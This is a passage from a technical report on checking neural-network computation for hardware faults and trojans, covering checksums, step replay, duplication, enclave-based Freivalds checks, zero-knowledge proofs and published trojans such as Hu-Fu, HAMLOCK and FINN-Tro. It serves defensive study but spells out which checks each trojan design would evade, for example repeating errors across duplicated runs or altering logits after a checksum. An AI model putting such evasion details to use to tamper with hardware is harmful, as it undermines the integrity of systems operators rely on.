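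The formula also can't detect a jump in the updates when the gradient's length falls or stays the same, because ΔG is then zero and the threshold becomes infinite. The gradient's length falls on many ordinary steps, and an error in the optimizer doesn't change that length. R is also insensitive to errors in single weights. In a group of a million weights, making one typical update 10 times too large changes the root mean square by about 0.005%.

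### Comparing copies of the training state

Large training runs usually process different data on different devices, add the gradients together and apply the same update to every copy of the weights. The copies should therefore remain identical. Comparing checksums or hashes of the copies' bits needs no tolerance and detects even a tiny error that one device makes in its own update.

Such differences can otherwise go unnoticed for a long time. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs. The copies of some weights drifted apart while the loss curve looked normal. The team took 10 days to notice and another 4 to find and fix the cause.

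Their tool, TrainCheck, looks for such problems automatically. According to *torchtest2* (2026), a related testing tool, TrainCheck records function calls and variables during training runs known to be good, infers rules that always held, and tests new runs against them. For example, a rule might require copies of a weight to be equal, or weights to change after an optimizer step. The University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025) reports that TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step, while existing methods caught two.

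Most of those errors came from distributed training software, compilers and frameworks, so the result doesn't show how well TrainCheck detects faulty hardware. A rule that copies must be equal would catch a hardware error in one copy, but a rule that weights must change would accept a change of any size or direction.

Comparing copies also has limits under any choice of rules. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that it misses errors in the forward and backward passes. The devices add their gradients before the update, so a wrong gradient from one device reaches all of them and the copies stay identical. Many programs also save memory by splitting the optimizer's moments among the devices. Each moment then has no second copy to compare, and the device that holds it sends the updated weights to the others even if they are wrong. A trojan present in every chip could also escape detection by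 making the same change in all copies.

A checksum on the gradient sum covers part of this gap. If two devices have gradients of [1, 2] and [3, 4], their checksums are 3 and 7, and the entries of the combined gradient [4, 6] must add up to 10. Each device only has to send one extra number. The check detects errors in the addition and the network transfer, within a tolerance for rounding. It misses a gradient that was already wrong on the device, because the device calculates the checksum from that wrong gradient.

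To catch wrong gradients, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* suggests adding a spare device, or group of devices, that repeats the work of a different one at each step and compares the gradients. With 1,000 devices, the spare adds 0.1% to the computation, but it checks each device only once every 1,000 steps. If a device makes errors on 1% of its steps, the spare would need about 100,000 steps on average to catch an error.

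### Replaying a step

Repeating a suspicious step works well against a fault that has just occurred, but it does not help if the error is already in the stored state. Suppose a second moment became 100 times too small in an earlier step. The repeated step starts from the same wrong value and produces the same large update, so the program finds no difference and treats the alarm as false.

Yi He's program goes back two steps because the harmful history values always appeared within two steps of the fault. It subtracts the last update from the weights, reloads the earlier data and restores the random seeds. To repeat the steps exactly, it must also restore the moments. It can calculate the old moments from the new ones and the gradient, with some rounding error, unless a value has become infinite.

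Going back further requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state. If an error stays hidden for thousands of steps, every checkpoint the operator kept may already contain it. A hash of a checkpoint only shows that the file hasn't changed since the program saved it.

ByteDance's diagnosis system, described in *SDCs in the Wild*, replays the exact training program and data that preceded a failure and has handled 40 incidents in production. Replaying the same data on the same hardware can also activate a trojan again, so a check for tampering needs either a replay on independent hardware or a cryptographic proof of the training step.

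### Small errors repeated over many steps

Most of these checks are designed to detect one large error, which is reasonable for random faults. Small errors that always push in the same direction can do more damage and are harder to detect. If a fault adds a constant 1% of the usual gradient noise to the gradient of one weight, no tolerance on a single step would catch it. Over 100,000 steps of AdamW with a constant learning rate, random noise moves the weight by about 316 normal steps because most of its pushes cancel, while the constant error adds up to about 1,000 normal steps.

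The true gradient limits this drift by pushing the weight back if the weight matters for the loss. If the loss barely depends on the weight, nothing stops the drift, but it has little effect on the training loss. A trojan could exploit this to change behavior that the training data rarely tests.

Errors that change the loss only modestly at first can also affect the final loss the most. *TrainSDC* corrupted 100,000 values at a time on 1% of training steps in two small language models. Faults in the feed-forward part caused large jumps in the loss, but later training mostly repaired them. Faults in attention's queries and keys caused only modest jumps but left the largest differences in the final loss.

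A checker could detect small, repeated errors more easily by keeping a running total, which means carrying its predicted sum of the weights forward from the start instead of resetting it to the actual weights after every step. Suppose rounding typically shifts the sum by 1 unit per step in a random direction, the tolerance is 4 units, and a fault in writing the weights adds 0.1 units every time. Each step would pass on its own, but after 10,000 steps the fault would have added 1,000 units, while random rounding would have shifted the sum by only about 100.

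This check is also derived, with no published test, and it assumes that rounding favors neither direction. Like any plain sum, it misses changes that cancel unless the checker uses secret random multipliers. Even then, the running total can only show whether the optimizer applied its updates correctly. If the division by √v makes each update slightly wrong, both the weights and the predicted sum include the error, so they still match.

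## General checks: duplication, trusted processors and proofs

Three methods can check any operation, including those that do not preserve a checksum: running it twice, moving it to a trusted processor, or requiring a cryptographic proof of the result. They depend on very different assumptions about an attacker.

### Duplication

Repeating an operation on the same unit catches a bit flip from a particle strike, which is very unlikely to recur, but misses any error that repeats.

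A trojan's designer can make the same error occur in both runs. Suppose a trojan in the exponential unit returns 1 instead of 0.14 whenever the input is −2. For the scores [2, 1, 0, 0], softmax subtracts the maximum and computes exp(−2) for the last two tokens. Both runs return the same wrong weights, so the check passes. A trojan triggered by a count of operations is easier to catch, because its payload may affect only one run. But the designer can keep the payload active long enough to affect both.

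A second unit on the same chip would catch a defect in the first, but not a trojan in the design, because both units would contain it. Comparing chips from two vendors, as CertiSum makes possible, reduces the risk of missing a trojan.

Changing the numbers in the second run also makes the same error in both runs less likely. Softmax gives the same weights whatever constant the kernel subtracts, so the second run could subtract 3 instead of 2. The inputs to the exponential unit are then −1, −2, −3 and −3, and the trojan corrupts the second exponential instead of the last two, so the two runs disagree. This variant is original to this report and has no published test. It would miss a trojan that reacts to the finished weights, since these are the same in both runs.

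Repeating a nonlinear step takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in BF16 takes about 680 multiply-adds per byte that the chip reads or writes, while SiLU takes about one operation per byte. Repeating SiLU inside the same kernel avoids the extra traffic, but both runs then start from the same loaded input and compete for the special function units. In tests by Dai and colleagues, duplicating softmax inside a fused kernel still added 31% to 63% to attention's running time.

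The comparison also has to be trustworthy. If the suspect chip compares its own results or evaluates its own checksums, a trojan could suppress the alarm.

### Slalom and Freivalds' check

Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, moved both the checks and the nonlinear steps to a trusted processor. They used an enclave, a part of a CPU that the hardware isolates from all other programs, including the operating system. An enclave can also sign a statement about the code it runs, which a remote user can verify. Running a whole network there is slow, so Slalom leaves the linear layers to an untrusted GPU:

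1. The enclave sends a layer's input x to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies x by the weights W and returns the result y.
3. The enclave tests y with a randomized check and stops if the test fails.
4. The enclave applies the activation function itself, which gives the input for the next layer.

The randomized check dates from 1977 and is named after its inventor, Freivalds. To test whether C = AB, the enclave picks a random vector s and compares Cs with A(Bs). For n-by-n matrices, this takes 3n² multiplications instead of n³.

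The check catches errors that row and column sums miss. In the earlier example, A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and the correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The wrong product [[20, 21], [42, 51]] has the same row and column sums. With s = [3, 5], Bs is [45, 61] and A(Bs) is [167, 379], but multiplying the wrong product by s gives [165, 381]. The check would miss this error only if the two elements of s were equal. A plain row checksum is the special case in which every element of s is 1, so it always misses this error.

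If the enclave draws each element of s from N possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/N. Slalom uses about a million values and runs the check twice, which lowers this limit to about 1 in a trillion per layer. For a network with 50 layers, Tramèr and Boneh put the chance of accepting any wrong result below 1 in 22 billion.

These figures require exact arithmetic, so Slalom converts weights and inputs to integers with 8 fractional bits and runs the check modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3. The conversion reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. A large language model would need a bigger prime, because sums of 8-bit products can reach about 2²⁹.

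The weights don't change during inference, so the enclave can compute Ws once and store it. Each later check compares two dot products, y · s and x · (Ws), which takes one multiplication for each element of x and y. The attacker must not learn s, just as with the secret check weights described earlier.

If the enclave computes Ws from the original weights, it also protects against the weight-replacing trojan by Warnecke and colleagues. With B as the weights and [1, 2] as the input, x · (Ws) = 45 + 2 × 61 = 167. If the trojan changes the 6 in B to 9, the GPU returns [19, 25], so y · s is 182 and the check fails.

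Slalom can also hide the input from the GPU. The enclave adds a random vector r to x before sending it, then subtracts rW, which it computed in advance, from the result. The purpose is privacy, but this should also prevent a certain pattern in the data from triggering a trojan, because the GPU receives only random-looking numbers.

Without this masking, Slalom ran most of the image networks tested 6 to 20 times as fast as the enclave alone. The largest speedup was 20.3 times, for VGG16, and masking reduced it to 10.7. The standard version of MobileNet, which does little arithmetic per layer, ran only 3.6 times as fast. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so it was at least about 2.5 times as fast as Slalom without masking for VGG16 and 14 times as fast for MobileNet.

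Slalom has no check on the enclave's own calculations. A trojan or defect in the CPU could corrupt an activation function undetected. Researchers have also found several ways to extract secrets from Intel's enclaves, and leaking s would defeat the check.

Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. Freivalds' check works for the matrix products in the backward pass, but the enclave would have to recompute Ws after every weight update. Gradients and weights also vary more in size during training, which makes it harder to choose a fixed integer format.

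### Data transfers for a transformer layer

In VGG16, nonlinear steps made up about 1.5% of the computation on one CPU thread, and Slalom moved just over 50 megabytes per image. It would move much more for a transformer because softmax needs every attention score.

The language model Qwen2.5-32B, used here as an example, has 64 layers, vectors of 5,120 elements, a feed-forward width of 27,648, and 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads of 128 elements each (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). The table estimates how many values would cross between the processors for each token in each layer of this model, averaged over a 4,096-token prompt.

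| Matrix product on the GPU | Values sent to the GPU | Values returned |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | 5,120 | 7,168 |
| Attention scores | 6,144 | 81,940 |
| Weighted sum of values | 82,964 | 5,120 |
| Output projection | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Gate and up projections | 5,120 | 55,296 |
| Down projection | 27,648 | 5,120 |
| Total | 132,116 | 159,764 |

At two bytes per value, this is about 2.4 gigabytes per layer and 153 gigabytes for the whole prompt. Attention scores and weights account for 56% of it, and their share grows with prompt length. Sending 8-bit inputs and returning exact 32-bit results would raise the total by about a third.

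The transfer would take at least 1.3 seconds over a connection that carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, roughly the rate of PCIe 5.0. Solberg's figures imply that processing the prompt takes about 2 seconds on one GPU, so the transfer time is large but not unreasonable. The enclave would also have to compute about 21 billion exponentials, and the GPU could no longer use fused attention, because the scores would have to leave the chip.

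Generating one more token at this context length would move about 58 megabytes, slightly more than Slalom moved for a whole image. It would also take 384 exchanges between the processors, six per layer, and each could start only after the previous one finished.

For a 4,096-token prompt, checking the scores with Freivalds' check would take less than 1% as many multiplications as computing them. During generation, the enclave could keep a running sum of the keys, each multiplied by a secret random number, and use it in place of Ws. This is a randomized version of the running key sum described earlier, and it is also untested.

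*Maverick* (2026) develops verified delegation of matrix-vector products for language models. Another option is to run the whole model on a GPU with its own trusted execution mode, which avoids the transfers. But this mode attests to the code that ran and relies on the hardware being sound, so a trojan in the GPU's exponential unit would leave the attestation valid. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the mode moves the trust to the chip vendor's keys, firmware and resistance to side channels. A small trusted circuit beside the untrusted units, like the one Das and colleagues propose, would shorten the data's path but still have to process every score.

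### Proofs for networks of additions and multiplications

With a cryptographic proof, the user doesn't have to trust the hardware that runs the model. The server (the prover) sends the result with evidence that it is correct, and the user (the verifier) checks that evidence on another machine. A trojan in the server can prevent the server from producing a valid proof, but has only a negligible chance of getting a wrong result accepted.

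*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) is an early system of this kind. Its proofs work on integers modulo a large prime and cover only additions and multiplications, so the network has to be changed to square each number instead of applying ReLU and to add neighboring values instead of taking their maximum. The user computes the final softmax.

The proofs use a protocol called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one random point. Suppose a layer squares the values [3, 1] and the prover claims that the squares add up to 10. The line f(t) = 3 − 2t passes through both values, at t = 0 and t = 1. The prover sends the square of this line, h(t) = 9 − 12t + 4t², and the verifier confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 10. The verifier then picks a random point, say t = 5, where h is 49. Now it only has to verify that f(5) is −7, whose square is 49. A prover that claimed a total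 of 11 would need a different polynomial, which could agree with the true one at no more than two points. With more values, the protocol repeats this step, halving the number of terms in the sum each time.

The claim about f(5) becomes a claim about the matrix product before the activation. The protocol works backward in this way until it reaches the network's input, which the verifier knows.

On networks with three and four layers, generating a proof added less than 5% to the server's work. Checking the proof was 8 to 80 times faster for the user than running the network. However, today's language models don't use squaring as an activation function, so this method would require a different model.

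### Lookup arguments

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) keeps the usual nonlinear functions and uses tables to prove that they were computed correctly. The prover and verifier both know a table of every allowed input and its correct output. The prover shows that each input-output pair in the computation appears in the table, without revealing the pairs.

Consider ReLU for inputs from −2 to 1. The table contains the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and each pair (x, y) becomes the single number x + 10y, which turns the table into −2, −1, 0 and 11. If a layer has inputs [1, −1, 1] and outputs [1, 0, 1], its pairs become 11, −1 and 11. The prover reports that 11 occurs twice and −1 once. The verifier then picks a second random number, say 4, and the prover shows that

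1/(4 + 11) + 1/(4 − 1) + 1/(4 + 11) = 2/(4 + 11) + 1/(4 − 1).

The left side has one term for each pair in the layer, and the right side has one for each table entry that occurs, multiplied by its count. If the hardware returned 1 for ReLU of −1, that pair would become 9, which is not in the table. The prover must commit to the pairs before it receives the first random number and to the counts before it receives the second, so it can't adjust them to make the sides match.

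The proof also catches swapped outputs, because each pair ties an output to its own input.

Large inputs would need huge tables, so zkLLM splits each input into parts. For a ReLU that also rescales its input, one table covers the rescaled value and another covers the remainder. If each table has 65,536 entries, the two replace a single table of about 4.3 billion entries. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar scheme that splits inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits.

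Softmax is harder because each output depends on a whole row of scores. zkLLM subtracts the same number from every score in the row so that the exponentials add up to 1. For [2, 1, 0, 0], this number is 2.49, and the exponentials are the usual weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. zkLLM then splits each shifted score into five digits and looks up an exponential for each digit. Multiplying the results gives the full exponential, by the same rule that Dai and colleagues use in their product check.

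The proof verifies the 2.49 indirectly, by checking that the row of exponentials adds up to 1. The row total is a weak test by itself, but the tables tie every exponential to its score, so only one shift gives the right total. Rounding requires some tolerance, so slightly different shifts also pass. With the settings that Sun and colleagues used, the total error in attention was about 0.01, which they compare to rounding in 16-bit floating point.

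The sigmoid in SiLU is a softmax with two inputs, x and 0, so the same method covers it. Normalization uses one lookup to scale down the input and another for the inverse square root.

On an NVIDIA A100, proving one pass of LLaMA-2-13B over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds. The proof was 188 kilobytes, and verifying it took 3.95 seconds. A one-time commitment to the weights, which prevents the prover from changing them later, took another 986 seconds.

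### Current proofs of inference

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) targeted much smaller models, and Solberg gives its proving time for GPT-2 as about 22 seconds on a CPU. *Sable* proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one Blackwell GPU. Per parameter and token, this is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although the hardware is newer. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

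Part of the improvement comes from using a prime of only 31 bits, but a small prime can hide errors. Arithmetic modulo a prime p can't distinguish two numbers that differ by a multiple of p, just as the checksum modulo 127 misses errors that are multiples of 127. Sable therefore proves bounds on every value to rule out such errors. The lookup identity has the same weakness. If a wrong pair appears exactly p times, its p equal terms add up to zero modulo p and the check misses the error. A 16,384-token sequence needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than p, so Sable divides them into groups of fewer than p.

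The proof covers rounding, clipping, softmax, normalization and the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. It also covers random sampling, because the seed depends on a number the user supplies. An answer that stops too early fails verification.

However, the proof is large, at 134.8 megabytes for the 4,096-token example, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one CPU core. It also reveals parts of the computation, and a user could reconstruct the weights after about 19,000 proofs, though this matters little for models with public weights.

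Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters. Solberg reports that it processes 1,024-token windows at about 111 tokens per second on one H100, in batches of 24. By default, each proof checks only one output token, and it doesn't cover random sampling. Song puts its proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the time an eight-H100 server takes to process the prompt.

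*NanoZK* (2026) uses 16-bit tables for softmax, activations and normalization. It measured complete transformer blocks only at a smaller scale, up to a vector size of 128.

### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove because each update depends on the one before it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training is often random and orders of magnitude more complex than inference. *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* reports a proving time of about one minute per update for a network with 10 million parameters, which is thousands of times smaller than a large language model. At that rate, proving 100,000 updates one after another would take about 69 days.

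Fine-tuning is more practical to prove if it changes only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs for this case that cover the optimizer updates and fail if the trainer skips or reorders one. The proofs allow for quantization error, so small errors can still add up over many steps.

A different kind of proof covers only the finished model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such a proof can certify that a saved model reaches a claimed objective value on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens on models with up to 13 billion parameters, estimated partly by interpolating from smaller measurements. Softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time in models of just over a billion parameters,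 while the linear layers took only a few seconds.

Such a proof would not reveal a faulty optimizer if the finished model still performed well on the auditor's inputs. A trojan that changed the model's behavior only on rare inputs could also go undetected. Replaying suspicious steps on independent hardware would check the updates themselves, but only those the operator chose to replay.

### Integer proofs and floating-point hardware

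The fastest full proofs verify an integer version of the model, while most language models run in floating point. Floating-point results vary between runs, so there is often no single correct answer to prove.

In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the BF16 model in 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. If the disagreements were independent, fewer than a quarter of ten-token sequences would match throughout. An operator who wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the integer version, because a proof of that version can't verify the BF16 model's answers. The accuracy loss may be acceptable, since the integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of BF16 on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

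Song proposes proving the floating-point computation directly. The server records its intermediate results, and the proof checks a random sample of them against rounding limits for each operation. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one operation to the next. In calibration runs on five models, the limits rejected no correct results among 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and expert computations, or among 1.96 million rows from other operations. The prototype took 450 seconds to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

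The method is meant to catch a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, and it is much weaker against a trojan. With the default settings, a provider could compute just under half of the work incorrectly, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output. If a trojan corrupted 0.1% of the computation, 105 random samples would have about a 10% chance of including any of the errors. Errors within the rounding limits would pass even if they were sampled. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) gives a theoretical treatment of proofs for approximate arithmetic, but no system yet checks every operation exactly on ordinary floating-point hardware at the scale of a large language model.

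The table compares the three methods, with duplication on a single chip. For the trusted processor, it assumes an extension of Slalom to transformers.

| | Duplication | Trusted processor | Proof of an integer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | Detects errors that don't repeat | Freivalds' check | Sumcheck |
| Softmax, normalization and activations | Detects errors that don't repeat | Enclave computes them | Table lookups |
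| Rounding and rescaling | Detects errors that don't repeat | Enclave computes them | Table lookups and bounds |
| Data movement and selection | Only if the second run loads and selects again | Enclave controls them | Covered, including sampling in Sable |
| Optimizer updates | Detects errors that don't repeat | Open problem | Small networks and limited fine-tuning |
| Overhead | About double for a separate run | At least 2.5 times slower than a plain GPU for VGG16 | 41 to 50 times the inference time in Sable |
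| What the user must trust | That both runs won't fail alike, and the comparison | The enclave's hardware and its maker | The verifier's machine, the committed weights and the cryptography |

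## Where hardware trojans have been placed and which gaps suit them

Researchers have built or simulated hardware trojans that alter a network's weights, the sums inside its matrix circuits, the outputs of single neurons and the final scores. A matrix checksum would catch some of these changes and miss others, depending on where the change happens and where the checker gets its numbers. The best-documented trojans target small image classifiers on custom chips or on FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. These results show which values are worth changing for an attacker, but they give little direct evidence about GPUs that run language models.

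### Neuron outputs

In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) consider an attacker in the supply chain of a chip with a trained network built into its circuits. The attacker knows the weights but not the training or test data, and wants the chip to misclassify one chosen input. The attacker can place the trojan in a multiplier, an adder or an activation function.

They simulated the attack on two seven-layer networks. One reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the other recognizes ten kinds of objects in small photographs from CIFAR-10. In each layer, they looked for a small set of neurons whose outputs could be changed to produce a wrong answer. The easiest hidden layer to attack was the digit network's fifth, where changing an average of 0.03% of the 5,880 neurons, or about two, was enough. In the output layer, changing one of the ten neurons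 could be enough. The altered networks gave the same answers as the originals on all the test images.

The number of neurons that need changing depends on the input the attacker chooses. In the second layer of the photograph network, a random image needed changes to about 30 neurons on average, while a realistic one needed about 270.

Clements and Lao also compared two activation functions, which gives some evidence about range checks. The output of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, while ReLU has no upper limit. The table shows the results for attacks on the digit network that used random images and aimed to produce a specific wrong answer. The neuron counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

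| Layer | Neurons in the layer | Neurons changed, ReLU | Neurons changed, tanh | Success, ReLU | Success, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,680 | 9 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 31,360 | 13 | 31 | 100% | 98% |
| 3 | 11,760 | 16 | 46 | 100% | 95% |
| 4 | 15,680 | 11 | 34 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 5,880 | 5 | 89 | 98% | 96% |
| 6 | 150 | 4 | 12 | 100% | 100% |

In the tanh network, the attacker had to keep every altered value within the normal limits, as if a range check were applied to each neuron. This constraint roughly tripled the number of altered neurons in most layers and multiplied it by 17 in the fifth, but the attack still succeeded in at least 95% of trials. So a range check would probably make a trojan larger without stopping it.

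The comparison tests range checks only indirectly, because the two networks have different activation functions and therefore different weights. A tool like Ranger would leave the ReLU network as it is and apply limits taken from its normal outputs. Those limits could constrain the attacker more or less than tanh's do.

A larger trojan may be easier to find by inspecting the chip or measuring its power use. As a defense, Clements and Lao suggest training the network to resist small changes, so that a trojan has to alter more neurons and leaves a larger physical trace. They did not test this defense, and in their experiments they counted neurons but did not measure the area or power of a trojan circuit.

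They also describe run-time monitoring as usually having very high overhead. The overhead is lower for matrix products, where the checksums Gao and colleagues measured added about 12%. The objection is stronger for activation functions, because an exact check has to process every element. A checksum would also give an attacker a reason to move the trojan from the multipliers and adders to the activation function. This would not weaken the attack, since Clements and Lao calculate the change needed in a layer's output after the activation function.

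### Sums and weights

Li, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Hu-Fu*, changed the adders in the convolution units, where a matrix checksum should work best. The attacker supplies both the accelerator and the software that prepares the model, and so can train a network that gives normal answers when it uses all its weights and the attacker's answers when it uses only some of them. When the trojan is active, the adders leave out the products that involve the other weights.

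In a photograph classifier, the trojan caused airplanes to be classified as automobiles, and automobiles as airplanes, in 92.6% of cases. When the trojan was inactive, accuracy was 91.78%, compared with 91.79% for the original network. The success rate fell to 70.4% on an accelerator that groups its additions differently. In a face recognition network that recognized 1,283 people, the trojan swapped two identities every time. In a simple simulation, it added almost no circuitry on an FPGA.

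A checksum can detect missing products only if the trojan does not also affect the prediction. In the earlier example, A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. If the adders drop the second product from every sum, the result is [[5, 6], [15, 18]], whose elements add up to 44. A checker that computes its prediction on separate circuits gets 134 and detects the error.

Huang and Abraham's original method would miss it because the checksums go through the same circuits as the data. For the first row, the faulty adders compute a predicted sum of 1 × 11 = 11, which matches 5 + 6. The other row and column sums also match, because dropping the same product everywhere gives the correct product of two smaller matrices.

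Secret random check weights would not help if the weighted sums also pass through the faulty adders, because the computation and its check would then share the faulty circuit, just as they can share a wrong row sum in attention. Computing the prediction on other hardware, as Slalom does, solves this. This analysis follows from the algebra, since Li and colleagues did not include checksums in their experiments.

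Other trojans change the weights. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* presents six trojans that gradually alter the parameters of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on an FPGA. They reduced accuracy by up to 83.6 percentage points, to as low as 15.2%, and added at most 136 logic blocks, or about 0.30%. A checksum detects these changes only if it uses sums of the original weights, as with the trojan by Warnecke and colleagues that replaces weights as they load.

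### Final scores

A classifier's last layer produces one logit for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the largest logit. An attacker who changes this layer's output doesn't need to calculate how the error would spread through later layers. Similarly, for attacks on stored parameters, *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that an attacker can favor a class by enlarging one of the last layer's biases, because the outputs depend linearly on them.

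In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) demonstrated a trojan that changes the logits directly. FINN is an open-source compiler that turns quantized networks into FPGA designs, with a separate circuit for each layer. The attacker modifies the compiler so that it adds the trojan to the last layer's circuit. The attack needs neither the training data nor the trained model, and it leaves the model file unchanged.

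The researchers ran the trojan on an FPGA board with a digit classifier and a photograph classifier. The table shows the accuracy when the trojan changed every fifth result and when it stayed active once triggered.

| Change to the logits | Digits, every fifth result | Digits, stays active | Photographs, every fifth result | Photographs, stays active | Does the plain sum change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
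| None | 92.96% | 92.96% | 84.19% | 84.19% | – |
| Raise one logit | 76.20% | 10.12% | 69.80% | 10.00% | Yes |
| Swap two logits | 89.67% | 74.74% | 81.38% | 68.97% | No |
| Lower one logit | 91.43% | 84.33% | 83.29% | 78.84% | Yes |

These numbers are about what you would expect. Raising one logit far enough makes the network give the same answer to every image, which is right about 10% of the time with ten classes. Swapping two logits ruins two of the ten classes, which lowers accuracy by about a fifth. Users would soon notice accuracy of 10%, so the experiment mainly shows that the trojan can be added without the compiler's tests detecting it. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to change far fewer answers.

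The trojan increased the use of the two main kinds of FPGA logic by up to 6.71% and 7.49% in the digit classifier, and by up to 2.50% and 3.98% in the larger photograph classifier. On-chip power stayed within 11 milliwatts of the original designs, which used 1.6 and 2.1 watts. FINN's verification did not detect the change because it tests one input at a time and resets the circuit before each test. Ahmed and colleagues leave it to future work to evaluate verification checkers as a countermeasure.

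*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025; presented at USENIX Security in August 2026) describes an attack on the logits that is split between the model and the chip. The attacker slightly changes the model so that a few neurons respond strongly to a certain pattern in the image, and the chip then alters the logits. On its own, the model still classifies images with the pattern correctly. On normal hardware, at most 0.6% of these images got the attacker's answer, compared with 93% to 100% on the altered hardware, depending on the network and the version of the attack.

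The abstract gives an overhead as low as 0.01%. Across the three accelerator designs, the extra area was at most 0.10%, and the extra power ranged from under 0.01% to 3.39%. The 3.39% increase is for an accelerator that uses only 0.7 milliwatts, so even a tiny circuit adds a noticeable percentage.

Amgain and colleagues call the hardware change practically impossible to detect because the circuit is smaller than the normal variation between chips, but they did not test any hardware detection method. They did test methods that inspect the model or its answers. Two methods that look for tampered models found none of theirs, and two that look for suspicious inputs did little better than guessing, even when the model ran on the altered chip.

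None of these methods verifies the chip's arithmetic. Running the same model on independent hardware should expose HAMLOCK whenever it acts, because the model gives the correct answer on hardware without the trojan. Separate range limits for each neuron, as in FitAct, might also detect the unusually strong responses that the attack depends on. A single limit for a whole layer could miss them if other neurons normally reach similar values. Neither rerunning the model nor setting limits for each neuron has a published test against HAMLOCK.

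The attack applies to custom chips for devices such as cameras and vehicles. Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs and CPUs because they are not designed for the low energy use these devices need, so the exclusion does not show that GPUs are harder to attack. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* notes that the evaluation covers only image classifiers. It also quotes a co-author who recommends inspecting finished chips and monitoring the model's internal behavior while it runs. Monitoring that stops before the last layer would still miss a direct change to the logits.

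### Checking the logits

A checksum detects a changed logit only if the checker reads the logits after the change. Suppose the correct logits are [1, 5, 2], which sum to 8, and a trojan changes the 2 to an 8. A checker that adds up the results inside the matrix circuit still gets 8 because the trojan has not acted yet. A checker that adds up the logits just before the program picks the largest one gets 14 and detects the error.

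A plain sum can't detect a swap because it doesn't depend on order. The correct logits [1, 5, 2] and the swapped logits [1, 2, 5] both sum to 8. With position weights of 1, 2 and 3, the correct logits sum to 17 and the swapped ones to 20, so the check detects the swap.

This check takes little arithmetic. The last layer of the photograph classifier that Ahmed and colleagues attacked has 512 inputs and 10 outputs, so computing it takes 5,120 multiplications. Verifying it with Freivalds' check takes 522, if a weighted sum of the weights is prepared in advance. For a language model with vectors of 4,096 elements and 128,000 possible tokens, computing the last layer takes about 524 million multiplications and verifying it takes about 132,000. The checker has to pass the same logits it verified to the step that selects the answer, since a trojan could otherwise change them after the check.

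### Coverage of the published trojans

The next table compares the trojans by placement, effect and cost, and gives the expected result of a matrix checksum.

| Trojan | Altered values | Reported effect | Reported cost | Would a matrix checksum detect the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Outputs of chosen neurons | 95–100% success in layers 1 to 6 of the digit network | Neuron counts only | In a multiplier or adder, unless the errors cancel; not in an activation function |
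| Hu-Fu | Sums in convolutions | 92.6% success on photographs, 100% on faces | Almost none in a simple FPGA simulation | Only if separate circuits compute the prediction |
| *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* | Weights | Accuracy down to 15.2% | About 0.30% more logic blocks | Only with sums of the original weights |
| HAMLOCK | Logits | 93–100% success | Up to 0.10% area and 3.39% power | Only if the checker reads the logits after the change |
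| FINN-Tro | Logits | Accuracy down from 92.96% to 10.12% | Up to 7.49% more of one kind of logic | Only if the checker reads the logits after the change and weights them by position |

The last column is based on algebra rather than tests. None of the experiments on the neuron-output trojan, Hu-Fu, HAMLOCK or FINN-Tro used an accelerator with matrix checksums. Researchers have mostly tested the checksums with random faults, so there is no measured detection rate for any of these four trojans. A working system could do worse than the table suggests if its checker shares circuits or data with the accelerator.

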